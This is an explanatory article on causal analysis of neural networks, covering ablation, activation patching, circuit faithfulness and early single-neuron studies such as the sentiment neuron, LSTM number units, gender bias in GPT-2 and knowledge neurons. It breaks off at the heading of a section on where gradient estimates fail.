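# Why causal analysis of neural networks moved away from single neurons, and the case for returning to them

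## Neurons, mediators and how a causal effect is measured

Causal analysis is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. The researcher changes a part while the network runs and measures the effect on the output. In probing, by contrast, the researcher trains a small classifier to detect some property, such as grammatical number, in the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

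A researcher first has to choose which unit to change. This unit is usually called a mediator because it lies on the causal path between input and output. Early researchers mostly chose single neurons. Later ones mostly preferred attention heads or units learned through a separate training procedure, partly because testing every neuron took a lot of computation and partly because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Which unit to choose is still an open question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from learned units.

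### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Much later work follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token's vector is a running total, which they named the residual stream. Every layer adds two terms to it, the output a of an attention block and the output m of an MLP block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron):

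r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at some token positions, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream at another position. The block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. It first multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, the up-projection, which gives a longer vector, often four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to each coordinate of that vector separately. A second matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. In symbols:

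h = σ(W_in · r), m = W_out · h

Some recent models, including the Llama 3 family, also multiply h by a second "gating" vector, coordinate by coordinate, before the down-projection. The rest of the scheme is the same.

Papers use the word "neuron" for the coordinates of any of these vectors:

- **MLP activations** are the entries of h, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. A neuron in the strict sense is one of these.
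- **MLP outputs** are the entries of m. Each is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the block.
- **Residual-stream coordinates** are the entries of r. Each adds up contributions from the token's initial vector and from every layer so far.

The word "neuron" is often used more loosely. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the coordinates of a layer's representation rather than the hidden units of the MLP. This looser usage also matters for the history of the subject, because Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work often compared learned units with MLP outputs and treated the result as evidence against neurons.

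### Why only MLP activations have a privileged basis

A vector has a privileged basis if something in the architecture singles out its coordinates, giving us a reason to expect individual coordinates to mean something. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate every residual vector in the same way, and adjust every matrix that adds to the stream or takes input from it to match, the network still computes the same function, apart from a small effect of layer normalisation (a rescaling step), but the coordinates hold different numbers. We therefore have no more reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something than a direction picked at random. The same is true of MLP outputs, because the network only adds them to the residual stream.

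This argument fails for MLP activations because of the nonlinearity. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We therefore cannot replace the coordinates of h with rotated ones and keep the same network.

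The nonlinearity encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues expected it to have this effect, but still found most MLP neurons hard to interpret.

In practice, though, the coordinates of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values on some input, which is very unlikely if concepts lie along random directions. The pattern persisted when they changed the layer normalisation, but it disappeared from the residual stream when they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. Those models performed just as well.

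They provisionally blamed Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update of each parameter separately. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the suspicion with a thought experiment. Suppose we rotate a network's parameter space, train the network, then undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent would produce the same network as it would have without the rotation, but Adam would produce a different one. On this account, the alignment is a side effect of training. Whatever the cause, a few outlier coordinates are weak evidence that every residual coordinate is a meaningful unit.

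### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary of mediation comes from causal inference, where Judea Pearl illustrated it with a drug. The drug acts on a disease directly. It also acts indirectly through a mediator, aspirin, which some patients take for headaches the drug causes and which itself affects the disease.

Vig and colleagues applied this to language models with the prompt "The nurse said that". In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The **total effect** is the change in the output when the input changes, which they expressed as a proportion, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the **indirect effect** of a mediator, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the mediator to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". To measure the **direct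 effect**, they changed the prompt to "man" and held the mediator at its "nurse" value. This kind of analysis suits networks better than patients, because a researcher can run the same prompt under any number of interventions but cannot observe how the same patient would have fared on a different drug.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, wrote the indirect effect as a plain difference:

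IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here x is the input, z is the mediator, and m is now a number computed from the output, such as the difference between the scores of two candidate words. z1 is the value z takes on x without intervention, and z2 is the value the researcher replaces it with. The "do" means that the researcher sets z to z2, rather than observing cases where z happens to equal z2. With this sign convention, a positive indirect effect means that the replacement lowered m. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, and others divide by the starting value as Vig and colleagues did, so the signs and sizes of effects are not directly comparable across papers.

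A toy network shows how far total and indirect effects can diverge. Its output is 2·h1 + h2. On the original input, h1 and h2 are both 1, so the output is 3. A changed input moves h1 to 0 and h2 to 3. The output is still 3, so the total effect is 0.

We now keep the original input and change one unit at a time. With h1 set to 0, the output is 1, so the indirect effect of h1 is 3 − 1 = 2. With h2 set to 3, the output is 5, so the indirect effect of h2 is 3 − 5 = −2. The change of input altered both units, but their effects cancelled, so someone who saw only the output would not detect either change.

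### Ablation and activation patching

The formula doesn't specify z2, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. **Zero ablation** replaces the unit's activation with 0. This is the simplest intervention, but the unit may rarely or never take that value, in which case the later layers receive input unlike any in training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how language models compensate for damage, makes this objection to zero ablation for most networks. **Mean ablation** replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. **Activation patching** replaces it with the unit's activation on another input.

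Applied to the toy network, with the mean taken over the two inputs, these interventions give the following indirect effects:

| Unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The two methods give h2 effects of opposite sign, and both are correct. Zero ablation measures h2's entire contribution to the output, which is positive, so removing it lowers the output. Patching measures how this particular input change affects the output through h2. The change raises h2 from 1 to 3, so the output goes up.

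A variant called resample ablation patches in values from randomly drawn inputs and averages the effects. It is easily confused with mean ablation, which patches in the average activation. Suppose a unit is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, and a later step squares it. Mean ablation passes on 1, which squares to 1. Resample ablation passes on 0 or 2, and the squares, 0 and 4, average 2.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher picks two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". She runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". She repeats this for each unit she wants to test. The choice of prompts determines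 what the experiment can find. Comparing the Louvre and Colosseum prompts picks out units that deal with the landmark. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out units that track the language. With any pair, the experiment can't detect units that behave the same on both prompts.

Ablation needs no such pair and detects more neurons, but it is less precise. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may lower the probability a model assigns to "is" after a singular subject, though the neuron has no general role in grammatical agreement. Patching from "The keys" into "The key" would not identify this neuron.

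Researchers can either patch activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour (noising), or patch clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda use hypothetical logic gates to show that the two methods can disagree. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still produces it.

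This redundancy can mislead anyone who tests neurons one at a time, because a neuron with zero indirect effect may still play a part. Researchers have found such redundancy in language models, where "backup" attention heads become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost contribution.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

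Few behaviours depend on a single unit. A **circuit** is a small set of units, and the connections between them, that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. To test a connection, a researcher can patch one edge of the network's computational graph. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), patching a unit changes what every later unit receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes what only one chosen later unit receives from it.

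Two scores are in common use for judging a circuit. Arora and colleagues define them with mean ablation. Let M be the whole model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, M∖C the model with the circuit itself ablated, and ∅ the model with every unit under study ablated. With m averaged over a set of test inputs:

Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

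Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit scores 1.8, the circuit's completeness is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" is misleading, because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

The "A or B" gate shows why one score is not enough. A circuit that includes A but not B can produce the behaviour on its own, so its faithfulness is 1. Ablating that circuit leaves B to produce the behaviour, so its completeness is also 1. That score would be worse only if the model performed better without the circuit than with it.

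### Kinds of mediator

Sorting this research by unit of analysis rather than by method comes from the survey by Mueller and colleagues (journal version 2026). The table follows their classification, roughly from coarse to fine.

| Mediator | What the researcher changes | Can one list and test them all? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer or block | The whole output vector of a layer, attention block or MLP block | Yes, there are only a few per layer | Yes |
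| Attention head | The output vector of one head | Yes; GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 | Yes |
| Neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP block | In principle; there are far more neurons than heads | Yes |
| Set of neurons | Several neurons at once | Finite, but n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 sets | Yes |
| Direction | One weighted combination of coordinates | No, there are infinitely many | No, the weights come from outside |
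| Subspace | The space that several directions span | No | No, for the same reason |
| Dictionary feature | One unit of a trained sparse autoencoder or transcoder | Yes, once the dictionary exists | No, learned on top |

The order is only rough, since a set of neurons is larger than one neuron and a subspace is larger than one direction. Granularity matters because a coarse unit can be trivially causal. All information passes through the full output of a layer, so replacing that output at every position with its value on another input gives the same result as changing the input. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, and the result doesn't show where in the layer the cause lies. Finer units can separate one cause from another, but there are more of them to search.

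Whether one can enumerate the candidates decides how the search goes. With heads or neurons a researcher can, given enough computing time, test each one and needs no prior idea of what she will find. Directions leave no such option. A direction has the form

d = α·h1 + β·h2 + … + b

with weights α, β and so on that stay the same across inputs. Someone has to find those weights, by fitting a classifier to labelled examples or by some other form of optimisation.

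A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for many directions at once, without labels. It encodes an activation vector h as f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e), where f is much longer than h but has few nonzero entries. It then approximates h as W_d·f + b_d. Each entry of f is a dictionary feature. A transcoder has the same kind of sparse hidden layer, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Training either one narrows the search from infinitely many possible directions to a finite list of features.

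Learned mediators may not match the network's own computation, which neurons are part of by construction. An SAE does not reconstruct activations perfectly, and a module trained to find a concept can learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Mueller and colleagues accept this risk for some purposes. They rate neurons as useful for locating a behaviour but weak for explaining one, because single neurons tend to be polysemantic (to respond to several unrelated concepts), and they suggest learned directions as a starting point for explanation. The 2026 work disputes part of the evidence for that ranking. Their broader position, that the best mediator depends on the purpose of the study, does not rely on the ranking being right.

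The toy network shows that the choice of mediator can change the measured effects. Its two units had indirect effects of 2 and −2, which cancel. The same activations can also be described by two perpendicular directions, one along 2·h1 + h2 and the other along h1 − 2·h2. The change of input leaves the value along 2·h1 + h2 at 3, so patching that direction has no effect. It moves the value along h1 − 2·h2 from −1 to −6, but patching that direction also has no effect because the output does not depend on it. Both sets of measurements are correct. If h1 and h2 are MLP activations, the nonlinearity acted on each of them separately, which is a reason to take the description in terms of units seriously, but the architecture gives no such reason if they are coordinates of the residual stream.

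## Single neurons as causes, 2017 to 2022

Researchers have studied neural networks unit by unit since the 1980s, when networks were small enough for a person to inspect every weight. Around 2017 they began to intervene on single units in much larger trained networks. Mueller and colleagues explain that neurons are appealing because they are the finest-grained parts a network already has, and researchers can test every one without extra training or a theory of how the network performs the task. Testing them all takes a lot of computation in large networks, but the first language models studied this way had only a few thousand units.

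### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on a collection of more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), an architecture older than the transformer. An LSTM processes text one symbol at a time and carries a memory vector C from each step to the next. In the standard version,

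C(t) = f ∘ C(t−1) + i ∘ C̃(t)

h(t) = o ∘ tanh(C(t))

Here ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, C̃ is new content that the network may store, and h is the layer's output. The gates f, i and o contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to output. A "neuron" in an LSTM is one coordinate of these vectors rather than an MLP activation. The gates and the tanh act on each coordinate separately, so an LSTM, like an MLP, has a privileged basis.

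The model had 4,096 such units and learned only to predict the next byte of text, without any labels for sentiment. Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the units' final values, using a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. When they inspected the weights, they found one unit that tracked sentiment. On film reviews from the website IMDB, its values formed two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

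Those accuracies come from probing and would be the same even if the network never used the unit. The causal evidence came from a second experiment, in which the researchers held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, though not perfectly so. One review written at −1 opened with "Great little item" before complaining that the item was hard to put on a crib. The experiment shows that the unit can change the tone of a text, but testing whether the network depends on the unit requires removing it.

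### Switching units off and on

David Bau and colleagues tested both directions in generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. Mueller and colleagues recount that Bau's group located units responsible for particular kinds of object, such as trees or windows, and checked their role by ablating them and by activating them artificially. These tests show whether the network needs a unit to draw trees, for example, and whether turning the unit on can make trees appear.

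In these cases a researcher knew which concept to look for. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) searched for important neurons without naming a concept first. They reasoned that separately trained translation models learn similar properties, so comparing the models could reveal which neurons mattered, without labelled data. Translation quality depended on the neurons they found, and many of these captured common linguistic phenomena. They could also alter translations in predictable ways by changing the activations of individual neurons.

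### Selective neurons and important neurons

The sentiment neuron attracted attention because its activity matched a concept that people recognise, and it is tempting to assume that such neurons matter most to a network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on image classifiers. They gave each unit a score for how strongly it preferred one class of image:

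selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

They then ablated the units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much the network's performance dropped without it. They did this in a small MLP trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a feature map, meaning the responses of one filter across the whole image.

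Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. On MNIST the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units did not appear to matter more either. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also identifies units that carry information about several classes, and got similar results.

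In the same paper, ablation harmed networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels more than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. If networks that generalise well rely less on any single unit, tests of single units may reveal less about the networks that people most want to understand.

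This work had limits, some of which Morcos and colleagues acknowledged. They measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as fur or wheels, and left open whether the result would extend to such features. They also scored damage over all classes together. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), looked at one class at a time and found that some units mattered a good deal for particular classes. Single units were also more specialised than directions obtained by randomly rotating the same activations, which supports the neuron as a unit of analysis. For overall accuracy, however, units had only a small advantage over random directions. This may be partly because ablating a selective unit can lower accuracy on one class and raise it on others, as *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes in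 summarising the early evidence.

Redundancy also complicates ablation. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), an experiment that removed many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial, even though removing the same kind of unit one at a time had not. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective instead of ablating units, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. Networks trained this way did not need selective units, and in some cases selectivity made a network worse. The 2023 paper adds that selectivity does seem to help during the first passes through the training data. These results show that a neuron's effect has to be measured rather than inferred from a striking response pattern, but they do not show that single neurons lack effects.

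### Number-tracking units in an LSTM

A model has to keep track of the singular subject "boy" while it processes the plural noun "cars" to continue "The boy near the cars" with "greets" rather than "greet". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that do this. They set each of the 1,300 units in a two-layer model (650 per layer) to zero in turn and counted how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Zeroing units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, had unusually large effects.

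| Subject and intervening noun | Example | Whole model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, plural noun | the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| Plural subject, singular noun | the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Singular subject, no noun between | the boy greets | 100% | Little change | Little change |
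| Plural subject, no noun between | the boys greet | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| Mixed sentences from a text corpus | – | 93.9% | 75.3% | Little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Guessing would give 50%, so removing one of its 1,300 units left the model close to chance on the hard sentences. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular. Unit 988 had no comparable effect on the corpus sentences, so a researcher who used only natural text could have missed it.

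Lakretz and colleagues then explained how the two units work. When a singular subject appears, unit 988 opens its input gate and stores the subject's grammatical number. Its forget gate then stays close to 1, which preserves the stored value, while its input gate stays mostly closed, so the next noun does not overwrite it. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops sharply. Its connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are among the strongest positive connections in the network (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean), and its connections to their input gates are strongly negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). As a result, the two number units keep their stored values while unit 1150 is active.

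No single ablation harmed performance on the short sentences, yet the researchers could decode the subject's number from the rest of the network. They identified ten more units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Ablating those ten together reduced accuracy on short sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. The trained language model therefore had the same kind of redundancy as the "A or B" gate. Testing one unit at a time would have found the two long-distance units but missed the ten short-distance ones.

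### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to transformers. They combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". Other templates included "The [occupation] slept because" and "The [occupation] was promoted because". In each prompt, they replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, so "doctor" became "woman". They intervened on neurons at the position of the profession word, using "neuron" in the looser sense of a layer coordinate.

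They used five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and repeated some experiments on five other transformers. In GPT-2 small the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in the same model with random weights, so the bias came from training. The effect was much larger for professions with a female stereotype (129.4) than for those with a male one (15.2).

The attention-head experiments used different sentences, including some from Winobias, a dataset about pronouns and stereotypes. One reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The likelier continuation is "was caring" if "she" refers to the nurse and "was screaming" if it refers to the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was the set of attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. Total effects were far smaller here, about 0.25 in GPT-2 small.

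Vig and colleagues then asked how many units it takes to reproduce the effect of changing all of them. They had two ways to choose a set:

- **Top-k** ranks the units by their individual effects and takes the k highest.
- **Greedy** selection starts with the best single unit and then repeatedly adds whichever unit raises the joint effect most. It can avoid choosing two units that do the same job, but it has to re-test the remaining candidates at every step.

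Greedy selection was computationally feasible for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Greedy selection required too much computation for neurons, so the researchers used top-k selection and added neurons in groups of 96. Changing about 4% of the neurons, a few hundred in total, matched the effect of changing all of them.

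They concluded that gender bias is sparse. This is a fair description of the result, but a set of neurons can match the full effect without containing every cause. Many of the remaining neurons lowered the effect when added. If three neurons contribute +3, +2 and −2, for example, the first alone matches the total of 3, but the other two are just as much a part of what the network does.

The location of the selected neurons also affects how to interpret the results, because 57% of them lay in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer. Replacing the entire embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word, so a large effect there reflects the input more than any processing of it. Vig and colleagues also saw that the same coordinate often had similar effects in neighbouring layers, and suggested that residual connections might be the reason. A coordinate of the residual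 stream persists from layer to layer, so a count of "neurons" can include the same signal several times.

Their most surprising result was that changing all the neurons together had a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. The researchers inferred that heads work mostly independently and that neurons reinforce one another.

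Some of this contrast may come from how they measured effects. Their measure is a ratio of probabilities, and separate influences on a ratio tend to multiply. If ten neurons each multiply the he-to-she ratio by 1.5, each has an individual effect of 0.5, and the ten effects add up to 5. Together they multiply the ratio by about 57.7, an effect of 56.7, even though no neuron changes what another does. With effects as small as those on the Winobias sentences, multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. Still, ranking neurons by their separate effects gives little information about the size of their joint effect.

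The results for attention heads also held in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that generate text word by word, but only partly in BERT and its relatives, which fill in masked words. None of the other models showed quite the same early peak and rapid drop in neuron effects across layers as GPT-2, and Vig and colleagues had no compelling explanation for the difference.

### Agreement in transformers

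In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method of Vig and colleagues to subject-verb agreement, which Lakretz and colleagues had studied in an LSTM. They wrote 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb came straight after its subject, and in others an adverb, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separated them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". They intervened by switching the subject between singular and plural, and measured the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They too treated the coordinates of each layer's representation as neurons.

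When the subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, far above those for gender bias. Grammar has a right answer, and training on text teaches a model to predict it. To see where the effects arose, the researchers averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, these averages increased with each layer up to the top. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the averages peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Nearly all of these effects disappeared in a model with random weights.

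Finlayson and colleagues interpreted the two patterns as two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for words further apart. The architecture could account for part of the contrast. If they intervened at the position of the changed word, as Vig and colleagues did, then a neuron in the last layer could affect only the prediction made at that position. This is the prediction being measured when the verb comes right after the subject, but when an adverb separates them, the model predicts the verb from a later position, which a last-layer neuron at the subject cannot affect. The result still shows that information about number has to move between positions before the top of the network, but that alone doesn't establish that the models compute agreement in two ways. XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures, which Finlayson and colleagues attributed to its training on many different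 word orders.

Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether the same neurons were involved in different structures. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar structures shared more of their top neurons than dissimilar ones. But for each model they showed the layer that best fitted their prediction, so this result is a best case. In larger models the strongest neurons had smaller effects, and the peaks were more spread out across layers.

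Analyzing attention heads produced no consistent, interpretable results for agreement, although a few heads had accounted for most of the head-level effect in the gender-bias study. Agreement later became a test case for circuits of dictionary features and circuits of neurons. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still lists the agreement study among the causal evidence that different constructions share mechanisms.

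### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) studied facts rather than grammar, and they worked with neurons in the strict sense, MLP activations. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as the name of a country's capital. To find candidate neurons, they raised each activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and added up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, to discard those that responded only to a particular phrasing. Setting the remaining neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. In case studies, they also tried to update or erase individual facts by editing the weights attached to these neurons.

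In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the term "knowledge neuron". They showed that the same editing methods could also control grammatical patterns, such as whether a noun follows "this" or "these". They also argued that someone who has learned a fact should be able to use it in other forms, and found that edits often failed to carry over to closely related statements. They did not deny that the neurons have effects, but they argued that MLP weights store complex patterns that affect which word comes next, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an overstatement.

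The earlier studies have the same gap between effect and meaning. Intervening on a neuron in sentences about nurses can show that it affects pronouns there, but not what it does in a recipe or a legal contract, so the neuron could have one role or twenty. Lakretz and colleagues came closest to a full account because they traced what their number units store, when they store it and which other unit controls them. But their evidence came from sentences chosen to test syntax. If unit 776 also tracked whether a quotation was still open, those sentences would not have revealed it.

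## What it costs to test every neuron

Lakretz and colleagues could zero each of their LSTM's 1,300 units in turn because the model was small. A current language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an exact test of each one takes a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). The researcher also has to repeat the test for every prompt pair and every token position of interest, because a neuron in a transformer takes a different value at each position.

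### Counting the forward passes

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. The table compares it with GPT-2 small. The table's figures are for one token position and 300 prompt pairs, the number Arora and colleagues used to find circuits for subject-verb agreement.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
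| Neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Passes to patch every head | 43,200 | 307,200 |
| Passes to patch every neuron | 11 million | 138 million |
| Possible pairs of neurons | 680 million | 105 billion |

A machine that runs 1,000 short prompts per second would take about five minutes to test every head in Llama-3.1-8B and about 38 hours to test every neuron. That is a lot of computation for one behaviour, but a well-equipped laboratory could run it. Testing every pair of neurons on the same prompts would take about 1,000 years. There are 2^458,752 possible sets of neurons, a number with about 138,000 digits.

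Greedy selection falls between these extremes, but Vig and colleagues found that it required too much computation for neurons in GPT-2. Building a set of 100 neurons this way means testing about 46 million candidate sets on each of the 300 prompt pairs, or nearly 14 billion passes in total. At the same speed, that would take more than five months.

Longer prompts require more tests because each neuron can be tested at every token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Smaller models also have far more neurons than coarser units. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which have 2 to 4 billion parameters, had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

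### Causes that single tests miss

Running all 138 million passes would still miss some causes. If a network's output is max(h1, h2), the larger of two neurons' values, and both values are 1, the network behaves like the "A or B" gate. Zeroing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, while zeroing both lowers it to 0. Mueller and colleagues base their account of causation on a test from the philosopher David Lewis, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. By this test, the output depends on the two neurons together but not on either one alone.

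If ten neurons are redundant in this way, removing any nine of them has no effect, so the researcher has to find all ten at once. Testing even every group of three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would require testing about 1.6 × 10^16 groups.

Denoising would reveal both neurons here, as it does for the gate, but in some arrangements both kinds of test miss the neurons that matter. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three neurons are active. Removing one neuron when all three are active doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring one when none are active.

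Averaging can also hide a cause. If a neuron changes the output by 3 on one prompt pair and has no effect on the other 299, its average effect is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such cases, including a unit that responded only to a particular name. Whether such a unit counts as important depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the behaviour in general or on that one prompt.

Patching random groups of neurons takes less compute than testing each neuron separately, and it still uses interventions. Kramár and colleagues estimated a neuron's effect as the average effect of the groups that contained it minus the average effect of those that did not. This is accurate if effects roughly add up. They don't in the max example, where the method gives each neuron an effect of half the output if each has a 50% chance of being in a group. That is a wrong estimate of the effect of ablating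 one neuron, but it shows that both neurons matter. In practice the groups usually have to be small, because patching half a network at once disrupts everything, and small groups rarely contain both members of a redundant pair.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the separate runs with a gradient. The gradient of the output measure m with respect to a neuron's activation h is the rate at which m changes when h changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the size of the intended change gives an estimate of the effect:

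estimate = (h_patch − h) · ∂m/∂h

Here h is the activation on the original prompt, h_patch is the activation on the other prompt, and we take the gradient at h. If patching would move a neuron from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated change in m is −0.3. We subtract the original output from the patched output, while Mueller and colleagues do the reverse. The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it treats the rest of the network as linear.

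The estimate takes far less compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient for every neuron in a single backward pass. Scoring all neurons at all positions takes two forward passes, one for each prompt in a pair, and one backward pass. For 300 prompt pairs, this means 600 forward and 300 backward passes instead of 138 million forward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the estimate uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

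Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked units by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted how many passes it took to find the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat the other shortcuts they tried, including patching random groups of units. It remained effective on a pair of unrelated passages, where patching does not isolate a single difference.

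They expected the method to work better on small units such as neurons than on whole layers, because patching a small unit disturbs the rest of the network less, which makes a linear approximation more accurate. They also took each neuron's value after the nonlinearity, so the estimate does not have to approximate that step.

### Where the gradient fails

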